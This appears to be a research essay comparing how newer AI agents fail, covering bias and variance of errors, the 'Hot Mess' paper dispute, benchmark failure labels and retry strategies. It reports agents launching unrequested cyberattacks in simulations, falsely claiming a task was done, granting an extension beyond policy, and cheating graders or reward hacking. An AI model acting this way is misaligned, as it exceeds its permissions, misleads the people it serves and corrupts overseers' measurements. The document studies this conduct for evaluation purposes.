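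Greater capability can raise or lower the harm rate. It reduces accidental harm, such as refunds of the wrong amount, which probably explains much of the improvement on τ-bench. But it also makes an attempted attack more likely to succeed. In Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. AISI's 29.2% and 6.3% count completed attacks, so some of the gap may reflect Astra's skill rather than a greater tendency to attack. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because AISI found that Astra also engaged in unsanctioned activity more often in general.

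Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took the harmful action less than half as often as Mythos 5 in the same simulation, so greater capability doesn't have to mean more attempts at harm. Anthropic found no single cause of Mythos 5's biased reading of the evidence, but training a model on more alignment exercises reduced that bias in a separate test. How a developer trains a model seems to affect how often it attempts harm at least as much as the model's capability does.

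The most likely explanation for the opposing results on Astra is that OpenAI's training made it better behaved in ordinary work but did not prepare it as well for long, difficult hacking tasks. A fairer comparison would run Astra and Sol on the same scenarios, from routine programming to cyberattacks, with safeguards on and off. It would count attempted and successful violations separately, and repeat each scenario often enough to show whether an agent that respected a boundary once keeps respecting it.

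## Whether stronger agents fail consistently or at random

One agent may fail the same tasks on every run, while another fails different tasks each time. In statistics, bias is the part of the error that repeats, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. A company gains more from rerunning a failed task when more of the agent's error is variance.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

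Suppose the correct refund is $60. One agent refunds $80 every time. Another refunds $40 in half of its runs and $80 in the other half. Both are $20 out in every run, so both have an average squared error of 400. The first agent's error is all bias, because its average refund is $20 too high and never varies. The second agent's error is all variance, because its average refund is exactly right. In general,

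average squared error = bias² + variance,

where the bias is the gap between the average result and the correct one, and the variance is the average squared distance of the results from their own average.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) defines error-incoherence as the variance divided by the total error. This ratio is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second. For a set of tasks, it is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors.

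On a pass/fail task, a run scores 1 or 0, the target is 1 and the average score is θ. Therefore

bias² = (1 − θ)²,

variance = θ(1 − θ),

total error = (1 − θ)² + θ(1 − θ) = 1 − θ,

and error-incoherence = θ(1 − θ) / (1 − θ) = θ.

So for one pass/fail task, error-incoherence equals the success rate. When an agent improves from 10% to 90% on a task, its error-incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.9, although the variance of its results is 0.09 both times.

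Over many tasks, the ratio is an average of θ, with each task weighted by how often the agent fails it. So if we pick one of the agent's failed runs at random and rerun that task, error-incoherence is the chance that the new run passes. It is 0 for agent A and 0.9 for agent B.

Over many tasks, the ratio can also fall as an agent improves. Suppose an agent has θ = 0.5 on half the tasks and θ = 0 on the rest, which gives an error-incoherence of 1/6. If it learns to pass the first half every time, its success rate doubles to 50% and its error-incoherence drops to 0, because it now fails only on tasks it never passes.

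### Which errors the paper measures

The result above applies to only some of the paper's figures. For coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues score every unit test as 1 or 0 and use squared error, so the ratio equals θ on each unit test. For multiple-choice questions, their main measure uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares probability distributions. They ask the leading models to give a probability for each option instead of picking one. A model that always gives the right option 60% has some error but no variance, so the ratio is not a success rate.

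They also report similar patterns with the Brier score, a squared-error measure, on multiple-choice questions. If a model picks one of four options and its wrong picks are always the same option, the Brier version again gives θ. If its wrong picks are spread evenly over the other three, it gives 1/3 + 2θ/3. Multiple choice can therefore distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from a model that guesses. A pass/fail grader records every failure the same way, so an agent that fails a task 20 times in 20 different ways has an error-incoherence of 0.

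A third version counts wrong answers. Variance sometimes reduces this error, because a model whose usual answer is wrong can only be right when it gives a different one. As a result, bias and variance don't add up neatly over a set of questions, and the researchers don't calculate a ratio.

### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, none of which is close to the frontier now. They used GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench Verified, and a set of questions about a model's attitudes, such as whether it would accept being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers or runs for each item. For GPQA and MMLU, they took three answers with each of ten different sets of example questions in the prompt, so part of the variance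 comes from differences in the prompt.

They grouped the questions by how long a model reasoned about them, and the coding tasks by how many actions it took. Error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning or more actions. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of different sizes had almost the same error-incoherence at a given reasoning length. On SWE-bench, o3-mini had the lowest error-incoherence on tasks with the fewest actions and the steepest rise as actions increased, while o4-mini started higher and rose less.

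Models generally do worse on the questions they reason about for longest. Under squared error, a lower success rate on a task means a lower error-incoherence, so the arithmetic alone would push the trend downwards. That it goes up anyway is a good sign that the effect is real. (On SWE-bench, o3-mini is an exception, since it solved more of the tasks on which it took more actions.)

To check whether hard questions were causing both long reasoning and scattered answers, the researchers split the answers to each GPQA question at that question's median length. They split the runs of each SWE-bench task the same way, by number of actions. The longer halves had about the same success rate as the shorter halves but much higher error-incoherence. Neither differences between questions nor the link with θ can explain this.

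Longer reasoning does not necessarily cause the scatter. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A model that is uncertain may both reason for longer and reach different answers on different runs. For coding agents, each extra action may also give the run another chance to drift. The researchers did not test the mechanism.

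### Larger models

The results for model size are much less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model (32 billion parameters) reasoned about them. On the easiest questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers describe that trend as noisy. It also rose with size on the hardest MMLU questions for Google's Gemma 3 models, but not for Meta's Llama 3 models. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

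Part of the rise in inconsistency on the hardest questions could result from higher accuracy. A larger model that gets a question right a third of the time is less consistent than a small one that nearly always fails it, even though it performs better.

The clearest rise in variance's share of the error came from an artificial experiment. The researchers wrote a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions, and recorded 20,000 of its paths. They then trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict each next step as a string of digits. The models had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. Each model then generated its own 2,048-step path from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models finished closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance, so variance made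 up more of the remaining error.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right goal before they learned to pursue it reliably. But the models always chose their most likely next digit, so a second run from the same starting point should take the same path. The variance in this experiment comes from different starting points, so it shows how consistently a model performs across many versions of a problem, not whether an agent repeats its failures on one task.

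The paper also includes an earlier survey of 15 people. Some listed 60 animals, well-known humans, organisations and AI models, others ranked the list by intelligence, and a separate group ranked it by coherence, meaning how far each entity seemed to pursue a single consistent goal. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey measured people's impressions, so it has little bearing on how agents fail.

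### The dispute over "incoherence"

The paper originally called this ratio "incoherence," and the researchers drew broad conclusions from it. They argued that if capable systems fail mainly through variance, future AI accidents will look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic first objected to the paper's use of the word "incoherent". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent can't pursue a goal. By the paper's measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost completely incoherent, though it hardly ever makes a mistake, and a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent. The critic saw no reason to find the first model's "incoherence" reassuring.

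The critic also thought that the paper emphasised the wrong results on size, because in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. In the artificial experiment, the small models' bias came from a lack of skill, which is not the kind of bias that people worried about misaligned AI have in mind. The critic believed that extrapolating from such experiments to superintelligent systems would be unjustified even if every trend had pointed the other way.

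The critic also disputed the paper's theoretical argument that only a vanishingly small fraction of systems that evolve step by step consistently optimise a fixed goal, so we shouldn't expect AI systems to become optimisers without a lot of effort. The critic answered that systems that produce grammatical English are also a vanishingly small fraction, yet training reaches them without difficulty. AI companies are also making that effort when they train agents to solve hard problems over long periods. The critic did accept that it would have been fair for the paper to report the effect of task length.

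The researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and that they had overstated the implications, particularly for superintelligence. They suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had studied, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues reports an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error-incoherence, and adds that the method can't measure hidden goals because it needs a well-defined target. The paper's abstract still predicts that failures on harder tasks will be more incoherent, and suggests that AI is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

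One of the researchers also defended the paper in a reply, arguing that AI companies work to reduce the total number of errors but not to change the mix of bias and variance, so the mix is worth studying separately. Trends measured in small systems have often held in much larger ones. A model that secretly pursued its own goal would show up as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. And if a powerful model's rare errors were mostly variance, its bad behaviour would at least not add up across copies of the model or over time.

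This defence works for the length result but not for the conclusion about goals. A model with a hidden goal has no reason to answer a chemistry question wrongly, so its bias on GPQA could be zero. More importantly, the measure compares separate runs, and an agent can be inconsistent between runs but still pursue a goal effectively within one of them. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs. If every scenario carried that same risk, Astra's error-incoherence for avoiding attacks would be 0.71, meaning that most of its error would count as inconsistency. Yet each completed attack was a long series of steps towards a definite end, and the runs without an attack would not reduce the harm to a company whose software was compromised.

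### Newer agents on Thinkingbox

The Thinkingbox results allow a test on much more recent models, because Li and colleagues report how many of the 507 tasks each model passed in all 20 runs and how many it passed in none. The remaining tasks are mixed, meaning the model passed them in some runs and failed them in others.

| Model | Never passed | Mixed | Always passed | Share of failures on never-passed tasks | Error-incoherence |
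|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 147 | 129 | 231 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 106 | 160 | 241 | 62% | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 222 | 215 | 70 | 64% | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67 | 358 | 82 | 35% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 334 | 128 | 26% | 0.28 |
| Kimi-K3 | 31 | 408 | 68 | 14% | 0.30 |

We calculated the last two columns from the published figures. Astra's 147 never-passed tasks are 29.0% of the benchmark, and it failed 41.7% of all its runs, so these tasks account for 70% of its failures. Error-incoherence is the average of θ(1 − θ) divided by the failure rate, where θ is a task's success rate. That average equals m(1 − m) minus the variance of success rates between tasks, where m is pass@1, and we get the variance from the published standard error. For Astra, the average is 0.243 − 0.209 = 0.034, which we divide by 0.417. A small correction for having only 20 runs per task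 brings the result to 0.09.

When Astra fails a task, a second run of the same task passes about 9% of the time, compared with about 30% for Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3's rate is lower than one might expect from its 408 mixed tasks because many of its failures are on tasks that it passes only occasionally.

Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same pass@1, as do Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, so the mechanical link with success can't explain the differences within either pair. On this benchmark, the two newest flagship models in the table mostly fail the same tasks repeatedly rather than at random.

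Greater capability alone doesn't explain the pattern, though. Opus 4.6 has less than half the pass@1 of Opus 5, but its results are about as polarised. (If its accuracy were the higher figure implied by the paper's chart, 71% of its failures would be on tasks it never passed.) Sol is newer than GPT-5.4 but has almost the same error-incoherence. Size doesn't explain the pattern either. Kimi-K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion, yet Qwen's error-incoherence is 0.28 by the same calculation. Differences in how the companies train their models seem a more likely cause, but nobody outside the companies can check this.

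Thinkingbox also allows a rough check of whether error-incoherence rises with task length. Tasks at the hotel group take about twice as many actions as those at the online shop. Error-incoherence was somewhat higher at the hotel group for GPT-5.4 (0.31, compared with 0.26 at the shop) and Kimi-K3 (0.38, compared with 0.35), but not for Opus 5 or Astra. This is very weak evidence against the finding of Hägele and colleagues, because the two companies' tasks differ in much besides length and even the hotel tasks average only nine actions. It does suggest the effect may be weak or absent in some newer agents on tasks this short.

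### Faulty tasks and other false signs of consistency

Impossible tasks make any agent's failures look systematic. Kimi-K3, the weaker model, passed all but 31 of the tasks at least once, so at most 31 can be impossible. Even if all 31 were impossible, and Astra and Opus 5 had failed every one of them, tasks they never passed would still account for 64% of Astra's remaining failures and 54% of Opus 5's.

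Ambiguous tasks are harder to rule out as an explanation. Part of Astra's apparent bias could come from consistently interpreting the rules in a defensible way that the grader rejects. The reply length limit could also have cut off its work on certain tasks every time.

Twenty failures also don't prove that θ is zero, because an agent that passes a task 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing 20 runs in a row. Since the Thinkingbox grader returns only a pass or a fail, the counts don't show whether an agent made the same mistake each time. Someone would have to compare the final records from the 20 runs to find out.

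### Why a small model can look consistent

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, even though calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with size. They suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a task in more ways.

That may be true, but their outcome consistency scores don't establish it, because an agent can also score well by failing every time, as small models more often do. The least accurate agent on Princeton's leaderboard, with a success rate of 17%, scores 0.80. After correction for the small number of runs, that implies an error-incoherence of about 0.08. The four most accurate agents come out between 0.16 and 0.30, so they more often pass a failed task when it is run again. By this measure, the least accurate agent is the most coherent of the five because its reruns of failed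 tasks hardly ever succeed.

A fair test of Rabanser and colleagues' explanation would compare large and small models on tasks where both have the same success rate. It would also examine trajectories, because a model with several good methods could use a different one each time and still pass every run.

Reasoning models in the same study were generally more reliable than their counterparts without reasoning. This is compatible with the finding by Hägele and colleagues that the errors left after long reasoning are more scattered, since they did not find that reasoning produces more errors.

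### What retries and voting can remove

If a reliable check detects each failure and the task can be restarted from scratch, retries fix scattered failures but don't help on tasks the agent always fails (θ = 0). One retry raises the overall success rate by the failure rate times the error-incoherence. On Thinkingbox, that would raise Astra from 58% to about 62%, Opus 5 from 66% to about 70%, Kimi-K3 from 57% to about 70% and GPT-5.4 from 65% to about 75%. GPT-5.4 would then overtake Opus 5, and Kimi-K3 would roughly match Opus 5.

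In voting, the agent performs the task several times and the software keeps the most common result, without checking whether it is correct. Suppose all the wrong results are the same. Voting over five runs then raises a success rate of 70% to 84%, but lowers one of 30% to 16%. With more runs, success on each task approaches either 100% or 0%. Voting thus turns variance into bias, and it makes an agent worse on the tasks it usually gets wrong.

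Voting across runs works better when the wrong results differ. If 40% of runs produce the right result and the other 60% are split equally among six wrong ones, the right result will win the vote if there are enough runs. So it matters whether an agent repeats the same mistake, and a pass/fail record doesn't show that.

Hägele and colleagues tested averaging, a method similar to voting. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Averaging didn't change the bias, but the variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, as theory predicts, so groups of 32 had about 3% of the variance of single answers.

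A company can't remove bias by running the same agent more times, but using a different model may help. Of the 147 tasks that Astra never passed, Kimi-K3 passed 116 or more at least once. However, Hägele and colleagues cite research which found that larger models tend to make more similar errors, even when they come from different companies. Agreement between two strong models is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

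Both methods also depend on being able to undo or postpone an agent's actions. An agent can answer an exam question 32 times and submit the most common answer, but it can't issue a refund five times to find the most common amount. A retry has a similar problem if the first attempt has already changed something. In 81% of the failed Thinkingbox runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent had called a tool that changes records and then finished normally. In 67%, the last tool reply also contained no explicit error, so nothing obvious would have prompted a retry. In 43%, the final records contained a change that should not have been there at all, and a second attempt would have started from those altered records.

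A company can partly avoid this problem by running the task five times on separate copies of the database, comparing the final records and applying only the version that most runs produce. This costs five times as much and works only for actions the company can rehearse. An email to a customer, a payment to another bank or a change to someone else's system takes effect on the first run.

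## What stronger agents do when they fail

On everyday work, the best agents still fail mainly by getting things wrong, rather than by overreaching, which means doing something that nobody asked for or allowed. A pass/fail record doesn't show what went wrong, so researchers read the runs, or have language models read them, and label each failure by type. These labels mostly contradict the idea that, as agents improve, overreach replaces inability as the main cause of failure on such work.

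### Six thousand failed runs

In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 6,627 tasks from 54 existing benchmarks and labelled failures from many kinds of work. The labelled failures come from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each run both in its maker's own scaffold and in a plainer one called Terminus-2. The labels cover only hard tasks, apparently the 1,311 that these same agents passed in at most a third of their runs.

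The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 describe the root cause of each failure in a sample, then grouped the descriptions into types. Two panels of people independently labelled 182 failed runs. Finally, Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 6,028 failed runs from 45 benchmarks, giving each run zero to three labels.

Shi and colleagues measured agreement between labellers with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

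where p is how often two labellers agree and c is how often they would agree by chance. The correction matters because two people who rarely use a label will agree on most runs without reading them carefully. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two panels reached 0.66, and Gemini reached 0.51 against the panels' combined labels. Gemini's agreement on other runs is probably lower, because the researchers spent 14 rounds adjusting the label definitions to improve its score on those same 182 runs.

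The table shows how often Gemini applied each label when the models ran in their makers' scaffolds. The last row combines six labels on which Gemini agreed poorly with people.

| Type of failure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong factual answer | 27% | 26% | 25% |
| Bug in the program's logic | 20% | 23% | 18% |
| Passed the supplied tests but failed hidden ones | 10% | 7% | 9% |
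| Delivered nothing | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| Blocked by the environment | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Code with invalid syntax | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Six less reliable labels | 18% | 18% | 17% |

The columns add up to only about 80%, so roughly a fifth or more of the failed runs have no label. In the labeled runs, models from three companies failed in similar ways, usually by producing a wrong answer or a program that ran but was incorrect.

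The models differed more in how they worked. GPT-5.4 tended to either solve a task quickly or give up. Gemini relied heavily on web searches and sometimes dropped a correct idea for a wrong one it had found online. The Claude models usually took about as many turns on easy tasks as on hard ones.

Some of the answers marked wrong were probably right. When people reviewed the hardest candidate tasks, they rejected about a third as broken. On several tasks from one benchmark, all 16 combinations of model and scaffold gave the same answer, and a manual check found that the agents were right and the answer key was wrong. The labelled runs come from more benchmarks than the final, cleaned set does, so many of these runs probably predate this check. The researchers also stopped using a label for reasonable answers that the grader had wrongly rejected, because the two panels couldn't agree on when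 it applied.

### Running out of time

Shi and colleagues ran nine models on the cleaned set, Harbor-Index, which has 82 tasks. GPT-5.5 in Codex did best, with a pass rate of 28%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The top three ran out of time in 18.7% of their runs, compared with 36.7% for the other six.

Weaker models fail more often, so comparing timeouts as a share of failures is fairer. Timeouts account for about 23% of the stronger models' failures and 39% of the weaker models'. When stronger agents fail, they more often finish and submit something wrong. Across all nine models, Shi and colleagues counted 361 near misses and 445 fundamentally wrong answers.

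The scaffold also has a large effect on timeouts. On matched tasks, 42% of runs timed out in Terminus-2 and 26% in the other scaffolds. The speed of the service running each model could matter too. But a weak agent doesn't necessarily stop early. In the larger study, GPT-5-nano was the weakest model and worked longest on the runs it failed, while GPT-5.4 stopped after about the same time whether it succeeded or not.

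### Two ways of misunderstanding a simulated world

A task that requires experiments shows more about where an agent's reasoning goes wrong. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places agents in simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics. An agent has up to 16 rounds to release particles and record how they move. It then submits a program that predicts their motion, along with an explanation of the law behind it.

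On 11 of the worlds, with five runs each, Claude Opus 4.7's predictions missed the accuracy threshold in 30 of 55 runs and GPT-5.5's in 20 of 55. Opus 4.7 did better on full passes, which also require a good explanation. Over all 22 worlds, it fully passed 26% of its runs and GPT-5.5 passed 22%.

Opus 4.7 read the record of each inaccurate run and chose one main cause from a fixed list.

| Main cause of failure | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
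|---|---|---|
| Did not consider the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Calculation failed when particles came close together | 2 | 8 |
| Experiments could not distinguish between rival laws | 8 | 1 |
| Code did not match the agent's own reasoning | 5 | 0 |
| Dismissed a real effect as noise | 4 | 0 |
| Ignored a warning from the fitting tool | 2 | 2 |
| Misjudged when to stop experimenting | 3 | 0 |

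In a world with hidden matter, Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could explain, and attributed the difference to noise and chaotic motion. In another world, it submitted its law after two of the 16 rounds.

A third world contained three kinds of particle that exerted different forces. Both models failed all five of their runs there. All ten submissions were based on the false assumption that the particles were alike, so a vote among the runs would still have produced a wrong law.

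Some of GPT-5.5's failures have more to do with numerical detail than with physics. In one simple world, it found the correct force in four of the runs it failed, but its program went wrong on a test in which a particle passed straight through the source, where the force becomes infinite. In one of these runs, GPT-5.5 smoothed the force near the source, a standard remedy, but not in the same way as the grader.

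Opus 4.7 labelled its own failures as well as its rival's, so small differences in the table are weak evidence. The contrast with weaker agents is clearer. Open models did about as well with randomly chosen experiments as with their own, so they seem to have gained little from choosing the experiments themselves. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a textbook force law even though the log contained no experimental data to fit. When the two strongest agents failed, they usually collected useful data and then misread it, or didn't run the one experiment that would have settled the question.

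### Why tool errors dominate on Thinkingbox

Thinkingbox gives a better view of change over time, because its researchers ran older and newer agents on the same business tasks and labelled all their failures by the same rules. Li and colleagues check each failed run against four descriptions, in this order, and use the first one that fits:

1. **Unrecovered tool error:** a tool returned an error, a precondition failed or a lookup found nothing, and the agent did not recover.
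2. **No change made:** the agent never took a required action, such as issuing a refund.
3. **Incomplete resolution:** the agent left the user's request unresolved or ended too early.
4. **Wrong state update:** the agent changed a record, but the final records are wrong.

The table compares three recent models with o3-pro, an OpenAI model from 2025. We multiply each share of failures by the model's overall failure rate to get the last two columns.

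| Model | Tool errors, share of failures | Wrong updates, share of failures | Tool errors, share of all runs | Wrong updates, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 1.9% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 2.0% | 32% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.6% | 8.3% | 31% | 2.9% |
| o3-pro | 67.4% | 27.8% | 54% | 22% |

The newest agents, Astra and Opus 5, have fewer failures per run from mishandled tool errors than o3-pro. These failures make up a larger share of their total because the other types have almost disappeared.

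The order of the rules exaggerates this pattern. A run can count as a wrong update only if none of the earlier descriptions fits. If a lookup fails and the agent then refunds the wrong item, the run therefore counts as a tool error, even though the wrong refund is what hurts the company. Agents that make more tool calls also have more chances to run into an error. About 18% of calls return an error for both Astra and o3-pro, but Astra averages 11.5 calls per run and o3-pro 7.5.

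In Li and colleagues' sample of failed runs by 12 models, 78% left a wrong value in at least one field of the final records, and 25% lacked a required change. Yet on average only about 10% of a model's failures are labeled as wrong updates. The 97% for Astra therefore means that nearly all its failed runs contain a tool problem it didn't overcome, and some of those runs probably contain wrong updates too.

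### An access request that only seemed to succeed

These problems overlapped in one failed run at Thinkingbox's digital bank. A new customer-support lead had read-only access to an administrative panel and asked for permission to edit.

The agent looked up the policy, the user's job and his current access, and found that he qualified. It then tried to grant the new permission directly, but the call failed with a message that he already had access to the panel. The agent should have removed the read-only permission, granted the new one, checked that it worked and recorded the change in a support ticket. Instead, it told him that it had updated his access, although he still had read-only access and there was no ticket.

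Under Li and colleagues' rules, this is an unrecovered tool error, but the agent also failed to make a required change and falsely reported success. The employee would discover the problem only when he tried to edit something.

In the 12-model sample, 85% of failed runs ended as if the work were complete. Not all of these runs ended with a false claim of success, since an agent that wrongly refuses a request can end the same way. In Advani's customer-service runs, the agent claimed in its last message to have completed an action in 36% of failures. Some false claims are honest mistakes. In the Harbor study, 5% to 10% of failed runs had passed the tests supplied with the task, so the agent had some reason to think it had finished.

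Stronger agents may be better at recovering when something misleads them. In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents packages of instructions and code that contradicted themselves. Three models read the flawed packages in nearly every run. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the flaw and failed in 30% of runs, Qwen3.6-35B in 24% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 12%. DeepSeek recovered in 56% of the runs where it encountered the flaw.

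None of these three models is at the frontier, and they differ in more than ability. Working around a bad instruction is useful, but an agent that does so readily might also work around a valid rule. A grader that checks only for task success would reward both.

### Passing without doing the task

An agent cheats when it passes the grader without doing the task as intended, for instance by obtaining the answer instead of working it out. The grader records these runs as successes, so the published failure rate doesn't include them.

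Cheating can distort every measure based on repeated runs. Suppose an agent can't do a task honestly but cheats successfully in 5% of its runs. Over 20 runs, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of passing at least once, so pass@20 will often count the task as solved. If the agent cheats successfully every time, its pass^20 and outcome consistency on that task are both perfect.

The way cheating is scored can greatly change a published result. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours of human work, depending on how it scored the runs with cheating. The lowest estimate counts those runs as failures, and the highest counts them as successes. The lowest is more useful to a company that wants the work done, but it may understate what Sol can do, since Sol might have completed some of those tasks without cheating.

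Other models have behaved like Sol. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) looked for difficult coding problems by measuring how much models' results varied between repeated runs. When the researchers read the runs, they found that nearly every model had tried to cheat, even in an environment hardened against it. Models differed in how often they tried and how far they went, and some cheated even after recognising that they were in a test. So when an agent passes a task only some of the time, a tester should check whether the passes are genuine.

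It can be hard to tell whether an agent has cheated or found a clever solution. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) avoids this problem with programming tasks in which one of the visible tests requires a wrong answer. Every correct program fails that test, so an agent whose program passes them all must have cheated. The instructions forbid bypassing the tests and tell the agent to stop and explain if it can't complete the task. The study covers 20,111 agents from six frontier models. A cheating rate measured on these tasks doesn't apply to ordinary programming, where honest work can pass all the tests.

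An agent that remembers earlier tasks can become more likely to cheat over time. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), each model played 20 sequences of text games in which it could remember the earlier games. Models often needed several games to discover a way to cheat, but once they had used it, they almost always cheated again. The researchers call this addictive, though a simpler explanation is that the agent had learned a method that worked. Runs without memory could therefore underestimate how often an agent cheats after weeks in the same job.

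### From inability to overreach?

Results on business tasks give little support to the idea that overreach is replacing inability. Some of Thinkingbox's wrong updates are clear examples of overreach. In one, every tool call worked, but the agent gave an insurance customer a third payment extension after looking up her history, which showed that she had already had the two that the policy allowed. But wrong updates of all kinds fell from 22% of o3-pro's runs to under 1% for Astra and Opus 5. The order of the labelling rules hides some wrong updates, but there is no sign of an increase.

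The choice of tasks explains part of the difference between studies. The Harbor researchers labelled failures on tasks that their three models usually failed, so those failures unsurprisingly look like inability. When Li and colleagues ran eight of their models on 164 short Python problems in the same software, success rates were between 91% and 95%. Astra solved 94.5% of the problems in all five of its runs, so it had almost no inconsistent results. o3-pro trails GPT-5.4 by 46 points on the business tasks but by only three on the Python problems.

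Some tasks also give an agent many more ways to overreach. A customer-service agent with a fixed set of shop tools can't attack another company, but an agent with a terminal and internet access might. When AISI ran three OpenAI models on the same simulated hacking tasks, the newest completed unrequested attacks most often. This is evidence that the agents themselves have changed, at least for long, difficult tasks of this kind.

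Changes in grading can also make failures look different. A grader that checks only the result may record a cheat as a success, so a closer review will find more overreach even if the agents haven't changed. A grader with a faulty answer key may mark a correct answer wrong, so the agent seems unable to do a task it completed.

The two kinds of failure can also occur in the same run. In *Coding or Cheating?*, the models cheated on hard problems, where they had the most to gain from a shortcut. An agent that gets stuck can stop and say so, hand in a wrong answer or look for another way to pass. A more capable agent gets stuck less often, but when it does, it can find more ways around the obstacle.

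Most graders give an agent little reason to admit failure. Unless refusing is the correct outcome, an honest admission scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, while an undetected cheat scores one. Developers who train agents on these scores therefore reward cheating.
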